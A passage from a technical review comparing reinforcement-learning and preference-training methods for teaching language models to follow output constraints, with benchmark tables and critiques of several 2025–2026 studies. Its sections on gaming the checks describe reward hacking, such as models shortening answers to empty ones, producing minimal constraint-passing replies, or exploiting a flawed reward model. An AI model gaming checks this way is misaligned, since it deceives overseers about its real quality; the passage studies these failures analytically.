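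The choice of reward mattered more for Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, on maths problems with output constraints. Without reasoning, it met all the constraints in 76.0% of answers after training with the fractional reward and 55.7% with the all-or-nothing one. But the all-or-nothing version solved more problems, so the two produced similar shares of answers that were both correct and compliant (19.3% and 20.2%). With reasoning, the fractional version also led on that measure, by 30.7% to 22.6%.

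Fractional rewards can also hide a requirement that the policy almost never meets. Yamashita and colleagues had a small policy write programs that print "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. The number 33 is the only multiple of both among the 60 test numbers, so a program that gets only that number wrong scores 59/60, or 98.3%. After about 154,000 sampled programs, the policy trained with GRPO and a fractional reward passed 98.07% of the checks on average but had a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly.

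### Two responses to the weaknesses of GRPO

*MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) points out two further problems with the advantage formula. Dividing by σ can magnify small differences. If three answers meet all ten constraints and a fourth meets nine, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had met none. The formula also discards the absolute level of the rewards, so an instruction the policy always follows and one it always fails produce the same advantages.

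MDP-GRPO makes four changes. It samples the answers in a group at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is, so that their scores differ more often. It adds a second advantage, which compares each answer with a fixed standard instead of the group:

$$\delta_i=2\sqrt{C}\,(r_i-0.5)$$

Here C is the number of constraints, and 0.5 is the expected score if each constraint had an even chance of being met. A bounding function then limits the size of both advantages and gives more weight to negative ones. This idea, like KTO, comes from prospect theory. The drift penalty is lighter for answers with a positive advantage.

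The fixed standard restores a signal when every score is the same, but that signal can be wrong. If all the backpack descriptions score 0.75 because each contains "waterproof", δ is +1 for each, so the update makes them all more likely. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed standard introduces a bias but consider it essential for stable training. They report that their method improved strict constraint satisfaction on Llama-3.2-3B by up to 5.0% over standard GRPO.

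Yamashita and colleagues' method, POLPO, compares answers by Pareto dominance instead of adding up the checks. It ranks one answer above another only if the first passes every check that the second passes and at least one more. Answer A dominates both B and C, but B and C are incomparable because B has all five facts and no commas, while C has no invented features. A fractional reward ranks B above C because B meets more constraints.

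POLPO then raises the probability of all rankings that agree with these comparisons. It scores each answer with DPO's implied reward, s = βℓ(x, y). Two rankings fit the example, A-B-C and A-C-B, and the loss is the negative logarithm of their combined probability:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}}$$

With only one comparison, the POLPO loss is the DPO loss. In the program-writing task, all 15 POLPO runs reached a 90% chance of producing a fully correct program. With GRPO, 7 of 15 runs reached that level using a fractional reward, and none did using an all-or-nothing reward.

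The gains on output constraints were smaller. On the data from Pyatkin and colleagues, POLPO met all constraints in 61.3% of answers, four points more than GRPO with a fractional reward. But ordinary DPO on the same Pareto comparisons reached 61.0%, so most of that advantage didn't depend on POLPO's loss. On MulDimIF, POLPO scored 90.1%, one point above GRPO. POLPO gets no training signal from a group in which no answer dominates another, such as B and C alone.

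### IFBench and unfamiliar constraint types

The test prompts in these comparisons came from the same datasets as the training prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues built a harder test, IFBench, to measure whether the training carries over to constraint types the model wasn't trained on. One of its prompts requires exactly five numbers in the answer.

The training set has 95,373 instructions. Each combines a request from the SFT data of Tülu 3, an open model family, with one to five checkable constraints. Some constraint types come from IFEval and others from IFTrain, a separate collection made for training. The reward is the share of constraints met.

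Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, used this data and reward to train five model setups of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. IFBench scores rose by 18 points on average, so a good part of the training carries over to unfamiliar constraint types. Yamashita and colleagues saw a gain of 30 points when testing on familiar types, although they trained a different model.

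By 2026, some open models scored far higher. The table gives the all-constraints rates, under strict scoring, that Chang and colleagues list for open models of 102 to 122 billion parameters. They tested Rufus-Air, Nemotron 3 Super, GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 themselves and took the other scores from public sources.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air | 95.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 93.4% | 76.1% |
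| GPT-OSS | 88.9% | 69.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 91.3% | 68.6% |
| Solar-Open | 88.0% | 57.7% |
| Mistral | 84.0% | 48.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 83.0% | 33.6% |
| INTELLECT-3 | 79.5% | 29.3% |

The models differ by 16 points on IFEval and by 48 on IFBench. Rufus-Air and GLM-4.5-Air start from the same base model, so later training accounts for the whole 43-point gap between them. Much of the gap came from SFT, after which Rufus-Air already scored 57.8%. A later stage of reinforcement learning on instruction following raised its score from 63.8% to 77.8%.

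High IFBench scores are weaker evidence of generalisation now than when the benchmark was new. Chang and colleagues removed 130 SFT examples whose wording overlapped with IFBench prompts, but such a filter doesn't remove examples that contain the same constraint types worded differently.

### How a model can game the checks

IFBench's programs check only whether an answer meets the constraints. If the shop rewards only its two hard constraints, even an empty answer gets the same reward as answer A. A policy that learns to write such answers is reward hacking, meaning that its measured reward rises while it fails to do what the reward was meant to measure.

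Training can favour the empty answer. If each word has a 2% chance of being followed by a comma, a 21-word description passes the comma ban about 65% of the time, while an empty one always passes. Over many groups, shorter answers get higher advantages on average, so the policy drifts towards them. The drift penalty slows this drift but doesn't reverse it.

Yoon and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They measured constraint satisfaction with IFBench's programs and had judge models rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the underlying request. When they trained five model setups with the verifier reward, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. For Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, the average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

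Some loss of quality could be unavoidable, since a model that ignores a constraint has more freedom to write a good answer. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model satisfied the constraints both before and after training. The constraints can't explain that loss, because the original model had already satisfied them with better answers.

Published models show the same trade-off. OLMo 3, an open model family, has public checkpoints from before and after its final reinforcement learning stage. Yoon and colleagues tested three such pairs, and in each one the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. That stage also trained the models on other tasks, so constraint checks may not be the only cause.

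Among frontier models, those with higher IFBench scores tended to have lower answer quality. Yoon and colleagues measured quality by averaging ratings from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model did well on the request alone, but quality fell when the constraint was added, and it fell most for the models that satisfied constraints most often. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the IFBench check but was rated 2.00 by the judges.

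The frontier comparison is weaker evidence of hacking than the training experiments, because obeying an awkward constraint may itself cause part of each drop, and because developers rarely publish their training rewards. The result still matters to anyone who chooses a model by its IFBench score. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, uses that score alone to rate instruction following.

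Pyatkin and colleagues had already reported a related problem and supplemented the verifier reward with a learned preference reward model. Running a second model during training takes more memory and computation, which Yoon and colleagues set out to avoid.

### CALIF's likelihood band

Yoon and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y, the best answer maximises

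$$\log p(y\mid x,c)=\log p(c\mid x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)+\text{constant}$$

The first term on the right concerns whether the answer satisfies the constraints, which the verifier reward measures. The second term, which the verifier reward leaves out, is how likely the answer would be if the prompt contained only the request. "Backpack" is an unlikely answer to "Describe this backpack", so its second term is low.

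Simply adding the likelihood to the reward causes a new kind of hacking, since repetitive text is very predictable. CALIF, their method, therefore rewards likelihood only within a band. Before training, the reference policy writes one answer to the full instruction and one to the request alone. CALIF computes the average log-probability per token of both answers, given only the request. The first value, ℓ₀, is the bottom of the band and the second, ℓ₁, is the top. If a new answer has the average ℓ and a verifier reward of r, its total reward is

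$$r_{\text{CALIF}}=\begin{cases}r & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0\\ r+\alpha & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1 \text{ and } r>0\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

with α = 0.1 in the main experiments. An answer in the band that meets no constraints gets no bonus.

Suppose the band runs from −1.5 to −1.0. If "Backpack" averages −5, it keeps its verifier reward of 1. Answer A, at −1.2, gets 1.1, and a text that repeats "a great bag" until it reaches −0.4 gets no bonus. Even a small bonus can matter, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. If two answers score 1.1 and two score 1, their advantages are +1 and −1, so the bonus alone decides the update. A comma would lower an answer's reward by 0.5, so the bonus can't make up for breaking a constraint.

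Across the five setups, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and kept answer quality at 4.59. This gain in constraint satisfaction is less than half of what plain verifier training achieves. The Qwen3-1.7B results show what each part of the band contributes.

| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality (1–10) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
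| Verifier only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier plus likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |

Without the lower length limit, the model went back to writing very short answers, and removing the upper limit made answers longer and worse. Strengthening the drift penalty could not replace these limits. At the penalty setting that fully preserved quality, verifier training raised constraint satisfaction by less than one point.

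CALIF needs no judge model during training, but the evidence for it relies heavily on judge models. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the trained models' answers using a prompt that mentions depth and creativity, so the ratings may be biased towards longer text. Length can't fully explain the ratings, though, since the longest answers in the table got the lowest rating. On three other benchmarks, which also rely largely on judge models, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while plain verifier training did so in 14.

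Yoon and colleagues also tried awarding the same bonus for a high judge score, following Pyatkin and colleagues. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the Tülu model reached a quality score of 5.43 and satisfied 26.9% of constraints, compared with 5.23 and 29.8% for CALIF.

An answer can be likely under the reference policy without being true. The policy may well assign "waterproof" a high probability in a description of a backpack, in which case answer B falls within the band and gets the bonus. CALIF preserves the model's usual standard of writing, including its tendency to make up details.

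### Effects on other skills

Constraint training can also make it harder to teach a model other skills afterwards. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths and on output constraints, in both orders. After constraint training, the models more often started a maths answer with the result instead of working through the steps, and they solved fewer problems even with 32 attempts.

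This left the model little to learn from in later maths training. In one run, 65.6% of maths prompts failed on all 32 attempts when the maths stage began, and 33.6% had mixed results. After 20 steps, only 1.6% still had mixed results, while 50.8% failed every time and 47.7% succeeded every time. The model had improved, but GRPO had almost no signal left because nearly every group of attempts had identical scores.

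In the reverse order, the models lost some of the maths ability they had just gained. A drift penalty strong enough to preserve most of it also produced the smallest improvement in constraint following. Each configuration had only one training run, and larger models may lose less maths ability. Rufus-Air's instruction-following stage came after training on reasoning and code, and its score on the AIME 2025 maths competition fell by only 1.2 points.

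### Checklist rewards for soft constraints

For soft constraints, developers can have a judge model score answers against a checklist, as CFBench does, and use the fraction of items met as the reward.

With 32 answers per instruction and eight constraints each, a judge that checks one constraint at a time must run 256 times per instruction. Wen and colleagues reduced the number of runs with the 14-billion-parameter judge they had trained, also called IF-CRITIC, which checks the whole list in one pass. They used it to train two models on 18,500 instructions, then repeated the training with two other scorers. One was QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, and the other was Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that did poorly on constraints in the tests described earlier. The table gives all-constraints rates on CFBench.

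| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 53% | 50% | 38% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 54% | 41% | 44% |
| IF-CRITIC | 52% | 59% | 41% | 50% |

With IF-CRITIC as the scorer, GRPO beat DPO by 7 points for the Qwen model and 9 for the Llama model. But the two methods trained on different data. The policy wrote ten answers per instruction before DPO training, and DPO used only the best and worst as a pair, while GRPO learned from 32 new answers each time. Yamashita and colleagues found that DPO on Pareto comparisons beat GRPO on one dataset and matched it on another, which suggests that GRPO's loss isn't the main reason for its lead here.

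The choice of scorer mattered far more under GRPO, where the best and worst scorers were 8 to 9 points apart, than under DPO, where the gap was 3 points. A plausible reason is that DPO pairs the best and worst of ten answers, which usually differ enough for even a poor scorer to rank them correctly, while GRPO uses every score and keeps training the policy against the same scorer.

GPT-4o judged the CFBench answers, so the trained models could have learned habits that judge models in general score highly. But training with IF-CRITIC also gave the best results on Multi-IF, where programs check the answers. On the first turn of Multi-IF conversations, GRPO raised the Qwen model's score from 76.1% to 81.9% with IF-CRITIC and to 78.6% with QwQ-32B, but lowered it to 75.3% with Skywork-Reward-V2.

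### Separate stages for soft and hard constraints

Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *STAIF* that a single reward suits neither soft nor hard constraints well, since soft ones call for comparisons between answers and hard ones have a definite result. They built 31,088 instructions in Chinese and English, averaging 7.8 constraints each, and trained in two stages.

The first stage covers soft constraints. For each instruction, a strong model writes one good answer and three bad ones. One bad answer responds to the instruction with half of its soft constraints removed, one with all of them removed, and one with their meaning reversed. The loss rewards ranking the good answer first, regardless of the order of the rest, so it has the same form as POLPO's loss for answers A, B and C. Using three bad answers instead of one raised Qwen2.5-7B's all-constraints rate on CFBench from 46% to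 51% after both stages.

The second stage trains the model with GRPO on the hard constraints, using generated programs as verifiers and a fractional reward. The table shows the percentage of responses that satisfy all their constraints, with strict scoring on IFEval and IFBench.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | IFBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 69.4% | 24.4% | 44% |
| Stage 1 only | 79.4% | 38.4% | 46% |
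| Stage 2 only | 80.2% | 37.8% | 45% |
| Both stages | 87.0% | 44.2% | 51% |

Training in two stages clearly works better than training in one, but that doesn't prove that soft and hard constraints need separate treatment. When Hong and colleagues used all constraints in both stages, DPO and then reinforcement learning, the model reached 84.5% on IFEval and 41.1% on IFBench. Separating soft and hard constraints added about 3 points on each benchmark, in a single training run. They report this comparison only for benchmarks of hard constraints, so it doesn't show whether separation improves performance on soft constraints.

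Hong and colleagues found no loss of general quality. The Qwen model's rating on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, went from 7.4 to 7.5 out of 10. But the kind of hacking that Yoon and colleagues found appears when the prompt contains a constraint, so a test of ordinary conversation can miss it.

### What verifier errors do to training

Suppose a judge accepts compliant answers with probability a and violating ones with probability b, and its errors are otherwise random. The average reward difference between compliant and violating answers is then a − b, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. The judge in the LIFT benchmark accepted 45 of 78 violations, so b is about 0.58. Even if it accepted every compliant answer, the difference would be only 0.42. Training would still favor compliant answers on average, but more groups would contain misleading comparisons, such as a tie between answers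 A and B.

Consistent errors are worse than random ones because more samples don't average them out. If the judge never penalizes "water-resistant", descriptions that use it become more common while the reward keeps rising. The shop would notice only if a person or a different judge checked the answers.

Checking programs also make consistent errors. In a check of around 1,000 hard constraints from STAIF, 96.3% of the generated programs were correct. If errors are independent and each instruction has about four hard constraints, roughly one instruction in seven has at least one faulty program.

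Wrong rejections usually do less harm than wrong acceptances. If a program misses a closing phrase because it is in bold type, the policy can learn to write the phrase in plain type, which still satisfies the user. But if a judge model accepts an invented feature, the policy learns to invent features. Judge models tend to accept wrongly, so soft constraints such as the ban on adding facts are most at risk.

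Chang and colleagues dealt with this by ordering their training stages according to how easily a model could game each reward. They trained on maths and code first and on open-ended preferences last, to shorten the time the policy spent optimising the least reliable reward. The instruction-following stage ran early, although it relied partly on a judge, and they report no serious hacking in it. Answers became about a third shorter during that stage, which can be a sign of hacking, but the model's score on AdvancedIF, a benchmark that assesses content as well as constraints, rose from 45.5% to 62.9%.

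## PPO, DPO and KTO compared on constraint adherence

Researchers rarely train one model with PPO, DPO and KTO on the same constraint data. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did so in *GAPO* and found very large gaps. When GPT-4o scored the models' product descriptions, PPO got 89.7 and DPO got 5.4. Other studies put DPO and KTO within a few points of each other, and one puts PPO far behind KTO. Much of this disagreement seems to come from differences in the training data and the source of the reward.

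### How GAPO works

Gu and colleagues claim that SFT on synthetic examples leads to hallucination, because a model that has only seen correct answers may take shortcuts. They also claim that preference training makes answers more or less likely without teaching the model to interpret constraints, so performance becomes unreliable when a constraint is new or slightly changed.

Their remedy uses altered-instruction pairs, which they call preferential prompts. They create each pair by changing or adding one constraint in the instruction so that the original answer no longer complies.

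Generative adversarial policy optimisation (GAPO) combines PPO with an idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples while a second learns to tell them from real data. Training has four steps.

1. The reward model learns to give 1 to an answer shown with its original instruction and 0 to the same answer shown with the altered one.
2. The policy writes new answers to the original instructions. The reward model trains on the earlier examples again and also learns to give these new answers 0.
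3. The policy trains to get higher scores from the reward model.
4. Steps 2 and 3 alternate until training ends.

The reward model is a Longformer with 0.4 billion parameters. Longformer is a bidirectional encoder, so tokens in the instruction can attend to the answer and vice versa. In a decoder such as Qwen, each token can attend only to earlier ones. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes decoders worse at detecting mismatches between instruction and answer. The disadvantage may be small, since the answer comes second and each of its tokens can attend to the whole instruction.

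As a side effect, step 2 trains the reward model to give 0 to everything the policy writes, even a description that meets every constraint but differs from the dataset's. The reward therefore partly measures resemblance to the dataset's answers, which SFT also teaches. Only the examples with altered instructions train the reward model to recognize a broken constraint.

During training, the highest average score for the policy's answers rose from near 0 to 0.95. This peak suggests that the policy had by then learned to produce answers that the reward model misclassified as dataset answers. Gu and colleagues take the rise as a sign of balanced training, but if the reward model sees equal numbers of dataset and policy answers and can't tell them apart, the most accurate score it can give is 0.5.

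### GAPO's results

Gu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks. The first uses 432 IFEval prompts for training and 108 for testing. The second is a larger version of the shop's problem, with products from 201 categories. Each prompt lists a product's properties and asks for a description of a certain length that conveys an emotion and uses every listed fact without adding others. GPT-4 wrote the training descriptions, and people checked them.

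GPT-4o judged the product descriptions, and three experts rated a sample of 1,000. The experts scored a description 1 if it included every fact and added no others, and 0 otherwise. The table includes SimPO and ORPO, two other losses that compare a good answer with a bad one but need no reference policy.

| Training | IFEval-based test | Products, GPT-4o | Products, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 75.4 | 45 |
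| SFT | 78.3 | 82.6 | 60 |
| DPO | 33.3 | 5.4 | 0 |
| SimPO | 30.6 | 2.9 | 0 |
| ORPO | 33.9 | 7.5 | 0 |
| KTO | 54.4 | 72.6 | 49 |
| PPO | 75.6 | 89.7 | 81 |
| GAPO | 83.9 | 90.2 | 89 |

The IFEval-based test has only 180 checks, the one total that fits the percentages Gu and colleagues give for nine categories of constraint. The score is therefore a per-constraint rate. GAPO passed 151 checks, SFT 141, PPO 136, the untrained model 104, KTO 98 and DPO 60. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the difference between SFT, PPO and GAPO. It could also explain why KTO passed 6 fewer checks than the untrained model, but not why DPO passed 44 fewer.

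Much of the improvement comes from the comma ban. The untrained model obeyed it in 3 of 17 cases, SFT and GAPO in all 17, and PPO in 16. The ban accounts for 14 of the 37 checks that SFT gained.

On product descriptions, GAPO led PPO by half a point when GPT-4o judged and by 8 points when the experts did. A third evaluator, a Longformer trained on 3,000 preference examples, put GAPO ahead by 6 points, but it is the same kind of model as GAPO's reward model and may favor the same outputs. The experts' ratings are better evidence that GAPO produced the better descriptions, although Gu and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

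The results don't show which part of GAPO helped, because GAPO differs from PPO both in the type of reward model and in updating it during training, and no experiment changes one without the other. Gu and colleagues attribute the success of both methods to encoder-based reward models, but their table lists a decoder, Qwen2.5-7B, as PPO's reward model, so a decoder was evidently good enough for PPO to reach 89.7.

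### Do the results support GAPO's claims?

SFT improved both scores, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it causes hallucination. The share of descriptions that the experts rated as having a missing or invented fact fell from 55% to 40%.

Still, this doesn't prove that SFT reduced invention, because the rating counts omissions and inventions together. Suppose 50% of the original descriptions left something out and another 5% invented something. If SFT changed these shares to 10% and 30%, the overall failure rate would fall from 55% to 40% even though invention rose sixfold. The experts recorded which kind of violation they found, but Gu and colleagues don't publish the breakdown.

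One published example shows how difficult the distinction can be. The task is to describe a backpack for carrying small parrots in about 50 words, including seven listed facts and conveying a sense of pride. The SFT model includes all seven facts and adds "stylish" and "spacious". GAPO's description puts the nylon safety straps "inside" the bag, a detail that is not in the printed list. The untrained model and the PPO model also describe the straps as internal, so the original product data may have contained this detail.

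Gu and colleagues praise GAPO's control of length in this example, but its description misses the 50-word target by almost as much as the SFT model's does. When split at spaces, GAPO's description has 58 words and the SFT model's has 40.

The claim about brittleness is also untested, because neither task checks whether a model can follow new or reworded constraints. The training and test prompts for the IFEval-based task use the same nine categories. The DPO-trained model's problem was broader than brittleness, since it failed even on these familiar constraints and lost abilities it had before training. For example, it passed 19 of 42 format checks, down from 37.

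### Why DPO may have collapsed

A high learning rate could have contributed to DPO's collapse on the IFEval-based task, where Gu and colleagues trained it at 10⁻⁴, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁷ on products. But KTO and PPO ran at the same high rate without collapsing. DPO also collapsed on products at the low rate, after at most about 100 updates, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

The results suggest that DPO, SimPO and ORPO collapsed because their losses compare two answers, which doesn't suit altered-instruction pairs. KTO and the reward models behind PPO and GAPO can learn from one labelled example at a time. An altered-instruction pair splits easily into two such examples, since answer A is desirable with the original instruction and undesirable with the altered one. This is an inference, because Gu and colleagues don't say how they gave these pairs to DPO, which normally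 needs two answers to the same instruction.

One of at least two ways to do it is to enter answer A as both the good and the bad answer to a single instruction. The two terms then cancel, so the loss stays at 0.693 and the model learns nothing. This would have left the score near 75, so it probably isn't what happened.

The other way is to compare answer A's log-ratio under the two instructions and ignore the Z(x) terms. The IOPO paper tested this, and it worked about as well as ordinary DPO. However, IOPO's data also included an answer that satisfied each altered instruction, while GAPO's data pairs each altered instruction only with an answer that violates it. DPO would make that answer less likely without showing the model what to write instead. Since the two instructions differ in a single constraint, the answer would probably become less likely under both, and the loss would still fall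 as long as the gap between the two log-ratios grew.

KTO would also lower the answer's probability under the altered instruction, but this effect weakens as the log-ratio moves away from the reference point. GAPO uses the altered instructions only to train the reward model, and its policy writes answers to the original ones. If the PPO baseline worked the same way, neither GAPO nor PPO directly lowered the probability of a correct answer.

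Training DPO on ordinary preference pairs, with everything else unchanged, could test this explanation. Gu and colleagues trained PPO and GAPO on ordinary preference data but report no such run for DPO. With 6,600 examples, using altered instructions instead of ordinary data raised PPO's score from 78.5 to 89.4 and GAPO's from 82.9 to 95.4, as judged by a Longformer.

### RPO and noisy preference pairs

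In an ordinary preference pair, the answer that meets more constraints may still break one that the other answer meets. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025; a different team from MuSC's) proposes rewriting the instruction to fix this.

In the backpack example, answer B ranks above answer C when answers are ranked by the number of constraints they satisfy. Training on this pair with DPO would reward the word "waterproof" along with the absence of commas and the complete list of facts.

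For each constraint that the chosen answer breaks, reverse preference optimisation (RPO) substitutes the opposite constraint, so that the answer meets the whole instruction. Either of two sampled answers can be the chosen one, so they give two training pairs.

| Original constraint | Instruction that favours B | Instruction that favours C |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 words | at most 50 words | at most 50 words |
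| No commas | no commas | at least one comma |
| All five facts | all five facts | leave out at least one fact |
| No other facts | at least one other fact | no other facts |

B meets all four constraints in the first new instruction and C meets only one, while the reverse is true for the second. In both cases the gap grows from one constraint to three, so a judge's occasional mistake is less likely to rank the wrong answer first.

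Both answers respond to the same rewritten instruction x′, so the Z(x) terms cancel. The loss is DPO's with an added margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(x',y^+)-\beta\,\ell(x',y^-)-\gamma g\big)$$

Here g is the number of constraints on which the two answers differ, and γ is the margin added for each difference. With the main settings of β = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, three differences add a margin of 0.15. The ratio between the answers' probabilities must then be e^1.5, or about 4.5, times larger to reach the same loss as in DPO.

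RPO can use almost any two answers, whereas perfect answers are hard to find by sampling. Huang and colleagues sampled five answers per query and found a perfect one to use as the good answer for 59% of queries with fewer than five constraints, but only 23% of those with five or more. Having GPT-4o-mini refine the best answer raised the 23% to just 28%.

Huang and colleagues checked 500 reversals by hand and found 8.4% unacceptable, while another 2.4% of the constraints had no opposite. One faulty reversal turned "must end with an exclamation mark" into a rule that replies must end with a period. These rules aren't opposites, because a reply that ends with a question mark breaks both. If errors are independent, the reversals in an instruction with three of them have a 71% chance of all being acceptable.

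The first instruction in the table reverses a factual constraint by asking for a fact that isn't on the list, so training on it teaches the model to invent one on request. Huang and colleagues see no fundamental difference between learning a constraint and learning its opposite. That seems reasonable for a rule about commas, but a developer who never wants the model to invent product features might prefer not to reverse factual constraints.

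### RPO against DPO and KTO

Huang and colleagues generated about 2,400 conversations of up to five turns and sampled five answers per turn from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the trained models on SysBench, which checks whether a model keeps following a developer's standing instructions over five turns, and on Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to three turns. The SysBench figures average the per-constraint rate, the all-constraints rate and a score for consecutive successful turns. The Multi-IF figures average the per-constraint and all-constraints rates under strict and loose scoring.

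| Model and benchmark | No training | SFT | DPO | KTO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SysBench | 52.1 | 56.4 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SysBench | 53.6 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, SysBench | 63.9 | 61.0 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, SysBench | 66.6 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Multi-IF | 66.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Multi-IF | 63.2 | 60.0 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 66.3 |
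| Llama-3.1-70B, Multi-IF | 75.6 | 73.5 | 75.9 | 75.6 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Multi-IF | 75.2 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 78.4 |

DPO improved SysBench scores by 6 to 10 points and never fell noticeably below the untrained model. This is strong evidence that training with DPO on constraints doesn't generally cause the collapse seen in GAPO. Huang and colleagues even used a high learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁴, although they trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights and tolerates higher rates.

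KTO scored slightly higher than DPO on both small models and lower on both large ones. The largest difference was for Qwen2.5-72B on Multi-IF, where KTO scored 5.8 points lower. Most of this gap came from the third turn, on which KTO scored 58.0, compared with 67.3 for DPO and 64.4 without training.

But KTO and DPO were trained on different instructions. To make KTO's labels cleaner, Huang and colleagues removed from each instruction the constraints that the best answer broke, and labelled that answer desirable. For the worst answer, they removed the constraints it met and labelled it undesirable. If B were the best answer and C the worst, both instructions would lose the ban on other facts, B's because B breaks it and C's because C obeys it. KTO would then learn nothing about that ban. The comparison therefore tests two ways of preparing data as well as two losses.

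RPO beat both methods in every row. It started with 20,000 pairs and DPO with 5,000, but the extra data doesn't explain its lead. With 5,000 pairs each on Llama-3.1-8B, RPO averaged 66.2 on SysBench and DPO averaged 62.5. DPO still averaged 62.5 when both had 20,000 pairs.

The margin accounts for part of RPO's advantage. Setting γ to zero lowered the same model's average from 67.1 to 65.5, still 3 points above DPO, so reversing the constraints probably contributed more. DPO also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, from 87.5% to 84.3%, while RPO raised it to 88.1% and KTO lowered it to 86.7%.

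### KTO against PPO on tool calls

A study of tool calls found the opposite ranking of KTO and PPO from the one in GAPO. To call a tool, a model writes a structured output that names a program and fills in its parameters. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces HiTEC, a method that trains models on typical mistakes, such as missing parameters, values of the wrong type and extra text around the call.

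HiTEC has Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct introduce one of these mistakes into a correct call. In one pair, the bad call passes a polygon-area tool an extra parameter that belongs to another tool. Cui and colleagues trained KTO on 12,000 labelled calls. For PPO, they first trained a reward model with the same bad calls. The table gives F1 scores for choosing the right tools and parameters on two benchmarks.

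| Model and benchmark | PPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Tool-Alpaca | 1.2 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Tool-Alpaca | 4.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Seal-Tools | 2.2 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Seal-Tools | 8.2 | 89.3 |

PPO did worse than no training at all. On Seal-Tools, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 37.3 without HiTEC and 2.2 after PPO.

Cui and colleagues trace the failure to the reward model. It was highly accurate on its training and evaluation data, yet it gave a high score to a response with comments inside the JSON and unrelated program code after it. The incorrect calls in its training data were mostly small edits of correct ones, so that data probably contained few responses like this one. KTO had no reward model for the policy to exploit.

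A JSON parser would have rejected the call in this response. The experiment therefore tests PPO with a poor reward model, and PPO with a reliable verifier might do far better. GAPO addresses the same weakness by training the reward model on the policy's latest answers. This could help explain why it beat PPO with a fixed reward model, although PPO also did well in that study.

Cui and colleagues rejected DPO because the good and bad calls in their data often differ by only a few tokens. They argue that DPO's gradient then approaches zero, and that the good call also becomes less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. Their training curves show this displacement, but they report no DPO benchmark scores, so it's unclear how much harm it did.

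The argument about the gradient is weaker. Where two calls differ, DPO still raises the probability of the right token and lowers that of the wrong one, as it does with "recycled" and "waterproof" in answers A and B. At the start of training, with β = 0.1, both updates have a weight of 0.05, the same as in any other pair. A shrinking gradient later in training can simply mean the model has learned to rank the pair correctly.

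The case for KTO also assumes that it pushes the good call's probability up harder than it pushes the bad call's down. If so, KTO makes the correct token more likely. With equal weights, the two pushes start out equal, so the assumption holds only if the bad call's probability moves further from the reference point than the good call's.

### Smaller gaps on general preference data

In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a better-controlled comparison, although their data concerns general quality instead of constraints. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with several methods at the same learning rate, running each method with four random seeds. The table shows the average all-constraints rate on IFEval and the standard deviation across seeds.

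| Training | Data | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 52.7% |
| SFT | 10,000 good answers | 52.3 ± 0.6% |
| DPO | 10,000 pairs | 54.9 ± 0.7% |
| ORPO | 10,000 pairs | 54.3 ± 0.6% |
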